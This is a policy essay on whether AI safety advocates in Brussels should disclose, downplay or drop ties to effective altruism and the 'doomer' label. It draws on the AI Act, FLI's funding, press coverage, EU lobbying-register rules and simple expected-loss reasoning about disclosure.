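# Whether AI safety advocates in Brussels should avoid the effective altruism and "doomer" labels

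## The labels, the groups and the press coverage in Brussels

Since 2021, organisations that warn of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have lobbied the European Union over the AI Act, its law on the technology. Some of them have staff, donors or friends in effective altruism, a movement that grew out of moral philosophy and charity evaluation and now counts AI among its main concerns. Journalists in Brussels and London have written about those links, mostly critically. The advocates disagree about whether to state the connection, keep quiet about it or end it. Much of what they have published on the question is anecdote from online forums, and much of the press coverage is opinion.

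### The names

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Part of it gives priority to risks from AI, and its members disagree about how large that part should be. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of EA organisers, describes one camp that sees EA as a legacy movement about to fade as AI safety grows, and another that wants to return to global health and animal welfare. The memo argues for a third course, in which EA takes on the whole transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Knowing that someone belongs to EA is therefore not enough to know what they think about AI.

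The movement is often associated with longtermism and existential risk. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk, or "x-risk", is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists have a special reason to care about existential risk, since extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. But someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within twenty years has enough reason to worry for the sake of people now alive, even if they aren't a longtermist.

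These definitions are largely undisputed. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies the social effects of automated systems, objects to both longtermism and EA, but its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes longtermism as attention to long-term risks and EA as the use of evidence to achieve "genuine positive impact", which most adherents would accept.

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who use it usually think the fear is silly or self-serving. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had criticized a "doomer industrial complex" backed by EA money. The largest funder in question was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which draws on Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Its spokesperson rejected the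 portrayal of its views as science-fiction gloom, praised AI's potential for science and growth, and called concern about its risks "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

Thousands of people call themselves effective altruists, but opponents also apply the label to organisations that disown it. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration took up the name as a term of attack in 2026. Critics have also coined broader terms. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru included EA and longtermism among seven techno-utopian beliefs that they named TESCREAL, an acronym that almost nobody uses to describe themselves.

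### The AI Act and the AI Office

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, matter most to safety groups. The strictest of these rules concern "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can add other models on the recommendation of its scientific advisers (Fortune, 2025). Providers of such models must look for systemic risks and reduce them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly. A voluntary code of practice followed in 2025. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Flores Moleón, 2026) treats the binding Act and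 the code as the EU's two main instruments on AI. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The legal definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It is broad enough to cover both loss of control over AI and discrimination. Someone has to decide which risk gets staff and attention first, so journalists can fairly examine the beliefs of the people who make that decision or advise on it.

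### The Future of Life Institute

Most of the Brussels argument has been about the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit working on extreme risks from technology. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in 2014. It began work in Brussels in May 2021, a month after the Commission published its proposal. Its two staff there were Mark Brakel, who had been a Dutch diplomat in Iraq, and Risto Uuk, who had worked for the World Economic Forum and researched trustworthy AI for the Commission.

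In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk answered questions on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, partly to recruit a third colleague. They said in *AMA* that FLI had two priorities in Europe, which were to mitigate "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. They had chosen the AI Act because it was the first AI law from a major regulator and might influence other regulators. They mostly approached national governments about weapons, since the EU has little say over defence.

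Their concrete requests were less exotic than the word "existential" might suggest. One concerned general-purpose AI, which the draft Act would have exempted altogether. On 21 March 2022 Tegmark told a European Parliament hearing, by video link, that such systems should have to meet the Act's Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, calls this FLI's debut at the Parliament. The other request concerned manipulation. FLI wanted the Act to count harm to society, where the draft looked only at psychological or physical harm to individuals. The team also signed up to a statement by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, on bias, discrimination and fairness. (How much of this FLI won is a question for the evidence on influence.)

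FLI's donors have attracted more attention than its amendments. When FLI published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, Reuters checked its entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbying organisations. Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’* that the Musk Foundation was the primary funder. They also named the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge, which they described as a London-based effective altruism group. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also called the Musk Foundation a major donor.

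FLI now describes its funding differently. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that Elon Musk gave seed money for a research grant programme soon after 2014, but that the largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin made one unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts the gift at $665.8 million. FLI says that Buterin has no role in its decisions, that Tallinn, another donor, has one vote among five directors, and that it takes nothing from AI companies.

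The two accounts are hard to reconcile. A gift of that size in 2021 should have far exceeded the Musk Foundation's contributions by 2023. The register entry may have been based on older accounts. A reporter who checked the official register in early 2023 would have found Musk and an EA group, but not the man who had supplied most of the money.

FLI's most recent filing in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows that it received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, almost all of it from the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on a website that compiles grant data, records a $162.6 million grant from FLI in the same year to establish that foundation. If that entry is right, the 2025 donation looks like FLI's own endowment coming back to it rather than money from a new donor. FLI spent $46.2 million that year, including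 $26.7 million on grants to other charities.

"Billionaire-backed" is a reasonable description of FLI's funding. FLI counts more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but a few very rich men account for most of the money. "EA-funded" has much less support. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's contribution at $1.9 million, less than a third of one percent of the sum InfluenceWatch gives for Buterin. Reuters gave no amount for Founders Pledge. The better evidence of a connection to EA is social, since FLI's Brussels team went to the EA Forum when it wanted to hire.

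### Other groups

Public documents contain little about the rest of the field. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank on EU technology policy, lists its supporters in *Our funding*. Its seed money, which covers baseline costs for five years, came from the Tanka Foundation and from Dutch co-founder Steven Schuurman's Dreamery Foundation. Funders of particular programmes include the British research agency ARIA, a climate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Giving What We Can, an EA organisation whose members pledge a share of their income. A reporter could call CFG an "EA-funded think tank" if hostile, or a "think tank founded on Dutch philanthropy" if friendly, by choosing which funders to mention.

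At least one group in Brussels works under the effective altruism name. Effective Altruism Belgium's *Help Shape EU Policy* advertises an event in the city on answering EU consultations about AI, biosecurity and alternative proteins. The organisers introduce themselves as Effective Altruism Belgium, alongside a think tank, the Global Policy Research Group, and a body that drafts AI safety standards.

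### The coverage

Politico Europe published its article on FLI, "Stop the killer robots!...", in November 2022. The press had already covered FLI by then. Ten months earlier, Brakel and Uuk had offered as a credential a list of outlets that had covered their work, including Politico's EU edition, Der Spiegel and the Frankfurter Allgemeine.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX earlier that November had damaged the standing of effective altruism. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading EA donor, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. A link to EA had mainly suggested earnestness and a fondness for calculation, and it now also suggested fraud. Bankman-Fried is not among the main FLI funders that Reuters took from the register in March 2023, so any embarrassment to FLI came through the movement's name. Hostile writers readily made the connection. Spiked's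 *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) named Moskovitz and the "convicted crypto-fraudster" as the billionaires whose money had bought respectability for fringe beliefs, and concluded that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". The article is polemical, and its main evidence of capture is that ministers had begun to talk about AI risk.

Laurie Clarke's 2023 article for Politico, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", used the word "doomers" in a political headline. The article was about the British government, not the EU, but other critics soon cited it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites it for the claim that in policy fights, existential risk has often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control over AI. Byline Times (2023), a British investigative newspaper, referred readers to it for more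 on the "Silicon Valley doomers" around Sunak.

Byline Times also did its own reporting on the government's AI taskforce. One member, the researcher Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's own research centre, which was a partner of the government for its AI summit. The newspaper asked the responsible department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and got no answer. It called him an "EA evangelist", though it also noted that he had been vocal about his support for the movement. The story's force came from the overlapping jobs and money, and a reporter could have written nearly all of it without mentioning EA.

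The subject came up again in Brussels on 25 March 2026, when MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, published the comment piece *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi describes effective altruism (EA) and an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights as two camps competing over which risks the EU should put first. He writes that "many officials" in the AI Office's safety unit have EA links, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe has growing influence there and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies. The public summary does not name the officials, give their number or explain what counts as a link, which might be a past job at an EA-funded institute or attendance at a conference.

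Bertuzzi's claim goes further than a story about lobbying by an outside group such as FLI, because it concerns how officials themselves will use the discretion the law gives them. Civil servants have duties of impartiality that lobbyists don't, so an undeclared allegiance would matter more in an official. But a view about which risks are most serious doesn't by itself amount to an allegiance, and it would be hard to staff a safety unit with people who had no such view.

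People in the movement have argued over how to take stories like these. In *James Herbert's Shortform*, a thread on the EA Forum, participants discussed an article that one of them said had an "underlying narrative of a covert group exercising undue influence over the government". One participant replied that opponents will attack any way of organising, calling a lone campaigner a would-be tyrant, a small group a conspiracy and a large group an uninformed mob. Another thought the critics had a point, and asked whether EA ought to be guiding society at all without wider participation. The thread doesn't show how common either view is.

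### Four practices

Advocates who talk about "avoiding the label" can mean any of four things, and people often use arguments for one to defend another.

The mildest way to avoid the label is not to lead with it. An advocate introduces herself by her employer and her proposal, and answers truthfully if someone asks about effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offers a rough example in its public wording in Brussels. On the EA Forum, FLI gave its first European priority as mitigating existential risk. On its AI Act website for a general audience, the *About us* page gives the first priority as promoting "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". The difference may partly reflect the website's later date. The website still mentions "large-scale, extreme risks" and links to a Twitter account named FLIxrisk.

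Rejecting the label means denying that it applies, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now does. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that FLI is not a longtermist or EA organisation and is "not affiliated" with either. This is a factual claim that outsiders can check. The Founders Pledge money, the Open Philanthropy grant and the recruiting on the EA Forum don't contradict it, since none of them amounts to membership or control, but a sceptical journalist could cite them alongside the denial.

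Hiding ties is different from both because it relies on someone else believing something false. An advocate hides ties by giving an evasive answer to a direct question, asking a guest not to mention that he works for an EA organisation, or leaving a funder out of a register that requires it. Until somebody asks, outsiders may be unable to tell hiding ties from not leading with the label, which is largely why people in the debate confuse the two.

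When a group stops taking EA money or a person leaves the community, the ties themselves change, not only the description. The motive need not be public relations. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that other people should lead, because effective altruists have become entangled with the companies building AI and are too ready to let it inherit the future. Many departures are less deliberate. In *JWS's Shortform*, JWS wrote on the EA Forum of people who were "explicitly or implicitly abandoning the movement", and of personally affiliating and identifying less with it. A policy analyst may stop thinking of herself as an effective altruist while an EA funder still pays her salary. If she then tells an official that she has nothing to do with EA, she is sincere in rejecting the label but conceals her funding.

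## The case for keeping a distance

An official in Brussels who hears "EA" may stop listening before the advocate gets to the AI Act, and an opponent who knows this can bring up the label instead of rebutting the proposal. This practical worry is why some advocates want to keep their distance, though few of them think effective altruism is shameful.

### How opponents can use the name

Most of the direct testimony from Brussels comes from two comments on the EA Forum. One is by someone who worked for Effective Altruism Netherlands and was asked by the host of an event in the city to hide their job, fearing that opponents would use links with EA to discredit the organisers. The commenter added that many effective altruists in policy feel they should keep their involvement secret, and called this "a very bad state of affairs". The commenter is very probably James Herbert, a co-director of EA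 Netherlands, since another participant credits Herbert with a partial answer on the subject.

In the other comment, a single sentence, the commenter had heard that using the EA label in EU policy circles had become "quite harmful" since a Politico article, presumably the one on FLI from November 2022. The commenter marked the remark "epistemic status: gossip", and later admitted to being confused and hoping that better-informed people would reply.

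The story about the host is better evidence than the rumour because it comes from someone who was there. It shows that at least one organiser in Brussels was afraid of the label. It doesn't show that any opponent had used it, though an organiser who deals with those opponents every week may well be a good judge of the risk. Asking a guest to hide their employer also goes beyond tact into concealment, which someone might discover. A person could agree with the host about Brussels and still refuse.

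*On owning our EA affiliation*, written by a full-time organiser for EA Switzerland, argues that people should be open about their ties to EA, so the organiser has no motive to exaggerate the harm those ties do. It reports that several people declined to speak at events, or even to pass on an invitation, for public relations reasons, and that this seemed to happen most in the policy world. One of them would happily have come if the event had had a different name. The affiliation was also part of the reason the organiser once failed to get a job. In the United States, Ozzie Gooen wrote of "multiple reports" of people losing out on AI policy jobs because of their history in EA. Those reports are second-hand, and a reader asked whether employers had said so or whether it was just something everyone in the network believed.

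The advocates' explanation for all this is that a group name lets a critic skip the argument. One commenter on the Swiss post said that any group identity creates a brand, and that an opponent can damage everyone in the group by attacking the brand. The commenter also thought that many people would accept reasoning about cost-effectiveness from a neutral source but reject it from effective altruists. The public summary of Bertuzzi's comment piece on the AI Office, for example, casts doubt on a whole unit by mentioning its officials' EA links, without pointing to a decision that they got wrong.

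Putting EA on a public profile is also hard to reverse, whereas someone who has kept quiet can still disclose it later. Another commenter removed a surname from an EA Forum account for this reason, judging the precaution worthwhile even for a 5% chance of the movement's reputation getting worse, combined with a later wish for a job outside it. That seems a reasonable calculation for a junior policy officer who hopes to move from a think tank to the Parliament or the Commission.

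An obvious objection to keeping a distance is that opponents will attack anyway. When Politico wrote about EA and the British government in 2023, some Forum members saw the article as a by-product of success. In their view, AI risk was no longer an odd idea held by a few academics. It had begun to motivate licensing proposals and limits on open-source models, and people who stood to lose from these would naturally attack whoever proposed them. Herbert (2023), in *James Herbert's Quick takes*, accepted that influence brings scrutiny but thought this kind was unusually harmful because it would make people in positions of influence less willing to associate with EA. I think the advocates of distance are only partly right here. A group without the EA label will still have opponents, but they will have to find other criticisms and won't be able to use the label to link the group to Sam Bankman-Fried.

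### What the label gets wrong

Some people also object that the label is inaccurate, which would be a problem even if everyone admired effective altruism. A development economist who commented on the Swiss post tells other development economists about being in EA, because they take it to mean an interest in cost-effectiveness. The economist doesn't tell strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who would wrongly assume the economist thinks AI risk is a big deal. "I don't take any actions to hide it," the economist wrote. Another commenter, after years of involvement, still couldn't say what the movement's principles commit anyone to, and found it arrogant to be "an effective altruist", as if other people were less effective or less altruistic. Both were glad to acknowledge the movement's influence on them.

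In Brussels, people may draw different false inferences. A listener may suppose that an EA-linked advocate for model testing is a utilitarian, or cares more about people in the distant future than about discrimination today. "Doomer" is even cruder, because it groups someone who expects extinction with someone who thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance and someone who mainly wants companies to stop thieves from copying their models. A person with no opinion about extinction could support FLI's 2022 requests on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

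Advocates can also describe their concerns in the language of EU law. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread at scale. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI does something its makers didn't want and can't stop. The code of practice goes further and lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess.

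An advocate might say that a future AI could escape human control and kill everyone, so nobody should build it until its makers can show that it is safe. In the Act's vocabulary, the argument is roughly that providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess whether a model could evade human oversight, and must reduce that risk to an acceptable level, because the foreseeable effects on public safety could spread across the Union. An official can act on the second version because it specifies who has the duty, what the duty is and which legal interest it protects. The official needn't hold any view about future generations to accept it.

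The term "systemic risk" obscures how severe a harm could be, though. It covers both a wave of automated fraud and the death of everyone, and an official weighing the cost of a safety test against the harm it might prevent should reach very different answers in the two cases. The term also obscures whether the harm could be reversed. The Act relies partly on companies reporting serious incidents and correcting what went wrong, which is a sensible way to learn from accidents only if people survive them.

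The translation also changes the demand, from nobody building the system to companies assessing and reducing a risk. Advocates who want better testing lose little by this, but those who want a halt have either given it up or stopped mentioning it to officials. Leaving it out is much closer to concealment than to plain language. The Act's wording therefore best suits people with moderate proposals, who are also the people the "doomer" label describes least accurately.

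Plainer words may also help with alliances. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post whose author dislikes the trend, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety. According to the post, they think EA led them to the right problem and has done its job, and they now want organisations and political alliances larger than a niche ideology can support.

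One case suggests that the same ideas can do well under another name. The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman launched the School for Moral Ambition in March 2024. EA clearly inspired the school, though he launched it with a book that is quite critical of EA. Herbert counted 13,800 new LinkedIn followers for the school in the 90 days before the launch, against 1,200 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and 700 for Giving What We Can, the two EA groups with the largest LinkedIn followings that he knew of. But Herbert thought Bregman's existing fame and the school's big budget and appetite for marketing mattered more than any difference from EA. The school also still involved people from EA, which a journalist could easily have found out. One of its co-founders had been a co-director of EA Netherlands and had helped found Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in EU technology policy.

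### Protesters, experts and shared donors

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, is concerned with a different association, between expert policy groups and street campaigners. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht's 2025 essay about American politics, argues against trying to create a mass movement for AI safety. Its examples include the protest group PauseAI and the publicity for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

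The argument is that a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while safety policy keeps changing because the technology does. Leicht says that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would be "basically unworkable today". The AI Act also uses the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission can amend it more easily than a movement can change its central demand. A road safety campaign can move from seatbelts to speed limits and point to falling deaths throughout, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects a popular movement to drift towards whatever brought its members in, such as fear for their jobs or dislike of big technology companies.

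Expert groups would then be blamed for the movement's mistakes. Few outsiders know the field well, so they would judge all of it by its most visible members, and opponents would make sure of it. Leicht considers the standard counter-argument, the "radical flank effect", in which noisy activists make moderates look reasonable. Research on other movements suggests this can happen only if the public sees the moderates as clearly distinct from the radicals. Leicht thinks that very unlikely here, because the same funders would probably fund both. He offers less evidence of shared personnel, mainly that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, has begun steering talent into movement-building as well.

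The point about money is the most useful part of the essay for Brussels, and it weakens the position of some of the people who might cite it. Leicht reports that senior American officials already watch where safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the major funders. The EU's Transparency Register makes such tracing easier. If a foundation pays for both a think tank and the protesters outside the Parliament, the think tank gains very little by taking "effective altruism" off its website. A change of wording would not satisfy AlgorithmWatch either, because it also criticises how funders divide their research money. Leicht instead proposes that funders should disassociate themselves from movement-building "very clearly" and that narrower groups with their own constituencies should do the popular work. The model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made headway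 by campaigning on child sexual abuse material.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Europe. Commission officials don't face voters, so expert credibility probably counts for more with them than it does in Congress, and losing it would do more harm. But the essay is mostly a prediction. Its main political example is the defeat of a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike out. Leicht credits the defeat to popular opposition that looked genuine, and says in a footnote that PauseAI's part was too small to change that impression.

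Herbert draws almost the opposite lesson from the press coverage. He thinks the quiet, expert strategy invites stories about covert influence, and that a larger public movement would draw less damaging criticism. He couldn't recall many reputable publications dismissing Black Lives Matter or Extinction Rebellion as uninformed mobs. Neither writer has data on which harm is larger, but both would consider a change of name alone irrelevant.

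### The objection from closeness to AI companies

The arguments so far treat distance as a way to protect safety work from a bad reputation. Williams, writing in the magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026, wants distance because the reputation is partly deserved. Williams argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead.

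Ties between effective altruism (EA) and AI companies are easy to find. The best-known is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist. Forlini reported that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could both benefit people and harm them.

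Effective altruists' friendships, salaries and shares at AI companies give the movement something to lose from a ban. An effective altruist could answer that these ties are deliberate. If a handful of companies are going to build dangerous systems, it is better that some of the people inside are frightened of them, and outside advocates who know those people will understand the technology better. But a regulator in the AI Office who takes advice on Anthropic's duties from someone with close friends there would still want to know about those friendships, even if the adviser avoids the effective altruist label.

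The philosophical half of the charge is harder to assess. Dan Hendrycks made a related charge in the same magazine, arguing that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Some people do hold such views, but most effective altruists who lobby on the AI Act are asking for rules to keep AI under human control, which would make little sense if they wanted it to take over.

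If Williams is right, an advocate should give up the money and the company ties but could keep talking about existential risk. The cautious host in Brussels wanted nearly the opposite. FLI would have little to change, since it already denies being an EA organisation and takes nothing from AI companies, but a think tank that depends on grants from Coefficient Giving would have to find another way to pay its staff.

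### Washington's attack on the movement

In September 2026 the Trump administration made the name "effective altruism" much better known. Leading figures in AI, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had warned about the dangers of the technology, and there were calls for slower development. President Trump replied on social media that fears of AI were a hoax comparable to "Russiagate". On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the American military into submission.

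These officials accuse effective altruism of obstructing the AI industry, while Williams accuses it of being too friendly with the industry to obstruct it. An advocate can't satisfy both critics by moving closer to the industry or further from it. Forlini describes the administration's campaign as an attempt to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. Those who favor keeping a distance say the label serves the same purpose.

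The attack could make the EA label less damaging in Brussels. Critics there have tended to present EA as the philosophy of Silicon Valley billionaires, a claim that is harder to maintain when the American government denounces EA for obstructing Silicon Valley. An official who has spent a year defending the AI Act against American complaints may feel some sympathy for anyone on the Pentagon's list.

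Donald Trump's hostility to effective altruism could also make the label more damaging, and this seems the more likely effect among the people advocates most need to persuade. Obscurity had protected the movement, but officials and journalists who had never heard of it now know it as controversial. European companies and politicians who want lighter rules can borrow the slogan. Officials who want to avoid another quarrel with Washington have a new reason to exclude EA-linked groups from discussions. Critics who object to longtermism on human rights grounds will not come to like it because Trump dislikes it. Any sympathy would come mostly from people who already favour strict regulation.

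Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The poll covered only Americans and can't show what caused the change. If European opinion is at all similar, advocates in Brussels may soon find it easier to talk about extinction than to admit to being effective altruists.

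## The case for openness

If an advocate keeps quiet about a tie to effective altruism (EA) and a journalist finds it, the journalist can report both the tie and the fact that the advocate didn't disclose it. James Herbert made a version of this argument on the EA Forum in 2023, after Politico's article on EA and the British government.

### The story of a covert group

Herbert blamed the stories of covert influence on what people in EA call the "inside game", which means persuading a few ministers and officials directly instead of building public support. He conceded that it was cost-effective, at least in the short term. After several rounds of replies he reduced the disagreement to four questions:

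1. Does a focus on the inside game expose EA to the charge of being a conspiracy? Herbert's answer was yes.
2. Could that charge undermine its work? Yes.
3. If EA moved some effort into public campaigning, would critics call it an uninformed mob and do as much damage? No, or not anytime soon.
4. Is it unquestionably acceptable to guide society without wider participation? No.

In most of the replies, commenters accepted that hostile articles do some harm but denied that a different strategy would prevent them. One argued that whoever has influence will face scrutiny. If Rishi Sunak had dismissed the risk and called for faster AI development, Politico might have written about how Silicon Valley accelerationists were shaping his plans. Another commenter thought Britain's new seriousness about AI was worth a few hostile articles. Herbert thought EA was in a worse position than the financier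 George Soros, whom Viktor Orbán attacks but the Financial Times and Politico praise. Politico was already publishing "scathing pieces" about EA.

The third question led to a long exchange about whether the press treats mass movements better. Herbert's main opponent pointed out that Fox News describes progressive movements as mobs. He added that in a YouGov poll on trust in the media, Republicans ranked Fox News second only to the Weather Channel. Herbert answered that the general public trusts it much less. The examples were nearly all American, so they are weak evidence of how the European press would treat a mass campaign on AI.

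A public movement would be slow and expensive to build, and Leicht's objections to one would still apply. But part of Herbert's argument doesn't need a movement. If three policy officers publish the names of their funders, they are still only three people and an opponent can still call them unelected, but the opponent can't claim to have exposed their funders. Openness also matters for the fourth question, because people can't object to someone's influence, or ask for a share in it, if they don't know about it.

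In response to Herbert's story about the Brussels host who asked him to hide his employer, another participant advised "strongly, strongly" against hiding beliefs. The participant argued that if opponents were already looking for EA links, EA should correct false accounts of itself more assertively, but admitted to not working in policy, where the downsides of being open seem to be greatest.

### What the Transparency Register makes public

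Some openness is compulsory. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) requires registered groups that don't represent commercial interests to publish their total budget for the last completed financial year and their main types of funding. They must also name each contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget, and state the amount. A think tank with a budget of €2 million therefore has to name a foundation that gave €210,000 but not one that gave €190,000. Groups must also list the organisations and networks they are affiliated with, so a formal tie to an EA body should appear.

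Registration is formally voluntary, but lobbyists need it to meet senior Commission officials. Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, explain that commissioners, their private offices and Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish minutes within two weeks. Other Commission staff are strongly advised, but not required, to check the register. Groups supply their own data, and the register's secretariat made 4,441 checks on existing entries in 2024.

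The rules on naming donors can miss a lot, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows. FLI prints its register number, 787064543128-10, on its AI Act website, so readers of its analysis of the law can look up its entry as a lobbyist. By its own unaudited figures, FLI spent about $17 million in 2024 and took in only $85,000 from individual and new donors. The rest came out of its endowment. If its spending counts as its budget, the threshold for naming a donor that year was about $1.7 million, twenty times what those donors gave in total, so the rules would not have required FLI to name any of them. On a natural reading, the rules would not have required it to name Vitalik Buterin either, because his gift arrived in 2021, but FLI names him on its website anyway.

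Readers may learn little even when a donor is named. The Bundestag's lobby register applies a similar test, and its entry for FLI names only the Lightcone Foundation, not the original source of the money. The EU rules also require only the contributor's name, not the names of the donors behind it.

The register doesn't show what non-commercial groups spend on lobbying either, because they have not had to give a lobbying budget since September 2021. LobbyFacts' page on The Future Society, another non-profit that lobbies on AI, lists "None declared" for lobbying costs, which looks evasive even though no figure was required. The same page records seven high-level Commission meetings and four people doing the work of two full-time lobbyists.

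The Transparency Register doesn't cover personal convictions. According to its *Guidelines*, its purpose is to show organised or collective interests, not those of individuals acting in a strictly personal capacity. An advocate doesn't have to declare that she gives a tenth of her income to charity, lives with people who work at Anthropic or has spent ten years in an EA group. The rules also exempt private and social meetings, and answers to an official's direct request for facts or expertise. Officials often need technical help with AI, and a safety researcher whom the AI Office asks how to test a model can reply without registering. The officials in Bertuzzi's article aren't covered either, since the register is for people who lobby the institutions, not those who work in them.

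A proposed EU law on foreign lobbying would change little here. The member states agreed their position on the draft on 2 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026) describes the draft as covering work on behalf of third countries, and The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) specifies non-EU governments. A private foundation in California isn't a government, so its grants to a Brussels think tank would normally fall outside the law.

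Under the register's code of conduct, registered lobbyists must always tell the institutions their name and who they work for, and must not try to obtain decisions dishonestly. A lobbyist who hid an EA employer from a Commission official would break the first rule, but someone who hid it from other guests at a private event probably wouldn't.

### When hiding pays

Suppose an advocate who states a tie loses L in meetings or goodwill. If the advocate hides the tie, someone finds it with probability p, and the advocate then loses D, which includes both the original prejudice against the tie and the damage from having hidden it. The expected loss from hiding is p × D, so hiding leaves the advocate better off only when p × D is less than L. With illustrative values of 10 for L and 40 for D, p would have to be below 25%.

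That margin shrinks because p, the chance of discovery, grows with time. If it is 10% a year, it reaches 19% after two years and 27% after three, so a plan that made sense for a single meeting fails over the life of one EU law. Old records also stay available. LobbyFacts, which two campaign groups run to help journalists track lobbyists, has register data going back to 2012, including details the official site no longer displays.

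Discovery also harms people who had no part in the decision. If exposure does 40 units of harm to the group that hides and another 40 to other AI safety groups combined, hiding benefits the field as a whole only when p is below 12.5%. The group deciding whether to hide has no selfish reason to use that lower threshold.

Hiding the tie can also be the better choice, for example for a junior policy officer who might lose a job by naming it. If the loss from naming the tie (L) is 30 and the loss from being found out (D) is still 40, hiding has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of discovery (p) is below 75%. Nobody has measured L, D or p in Brussels, and the anecdotes about lost jobs and invitations are mostly evidence about L.

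Of the four practices, not leading with the label usually does an advocate less harm than either hiding the tie or announcing it. If she leaves EA out of her introduction but answers truthfully if asked, she loses L only if the subject comes up. If the chance of that is q, her expected loss is q × L. With q at 50% and L back at 10, she expects to lose 5, compared with 10 if she announces the tie. Hiding it would be better only if the expected loss were below 5, which would require a chance of discovery below 12.5%.

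This assumes that a late answer does no more harm than an early one. An official who learns of the tie at the third meeting may feel misled even though nobody lied. If a late answer does 15 units of harm instead of 10, waiting does less expected harm only while q is below two-thirds. Above that, the advocate does better to raise the subject herself. The name has been in the news since MLex's article on the AI Office and the Trump administration's campaign, and more officials will now think to ask. Waiting is especially unwise when anyone can look up the funding tie in the register.

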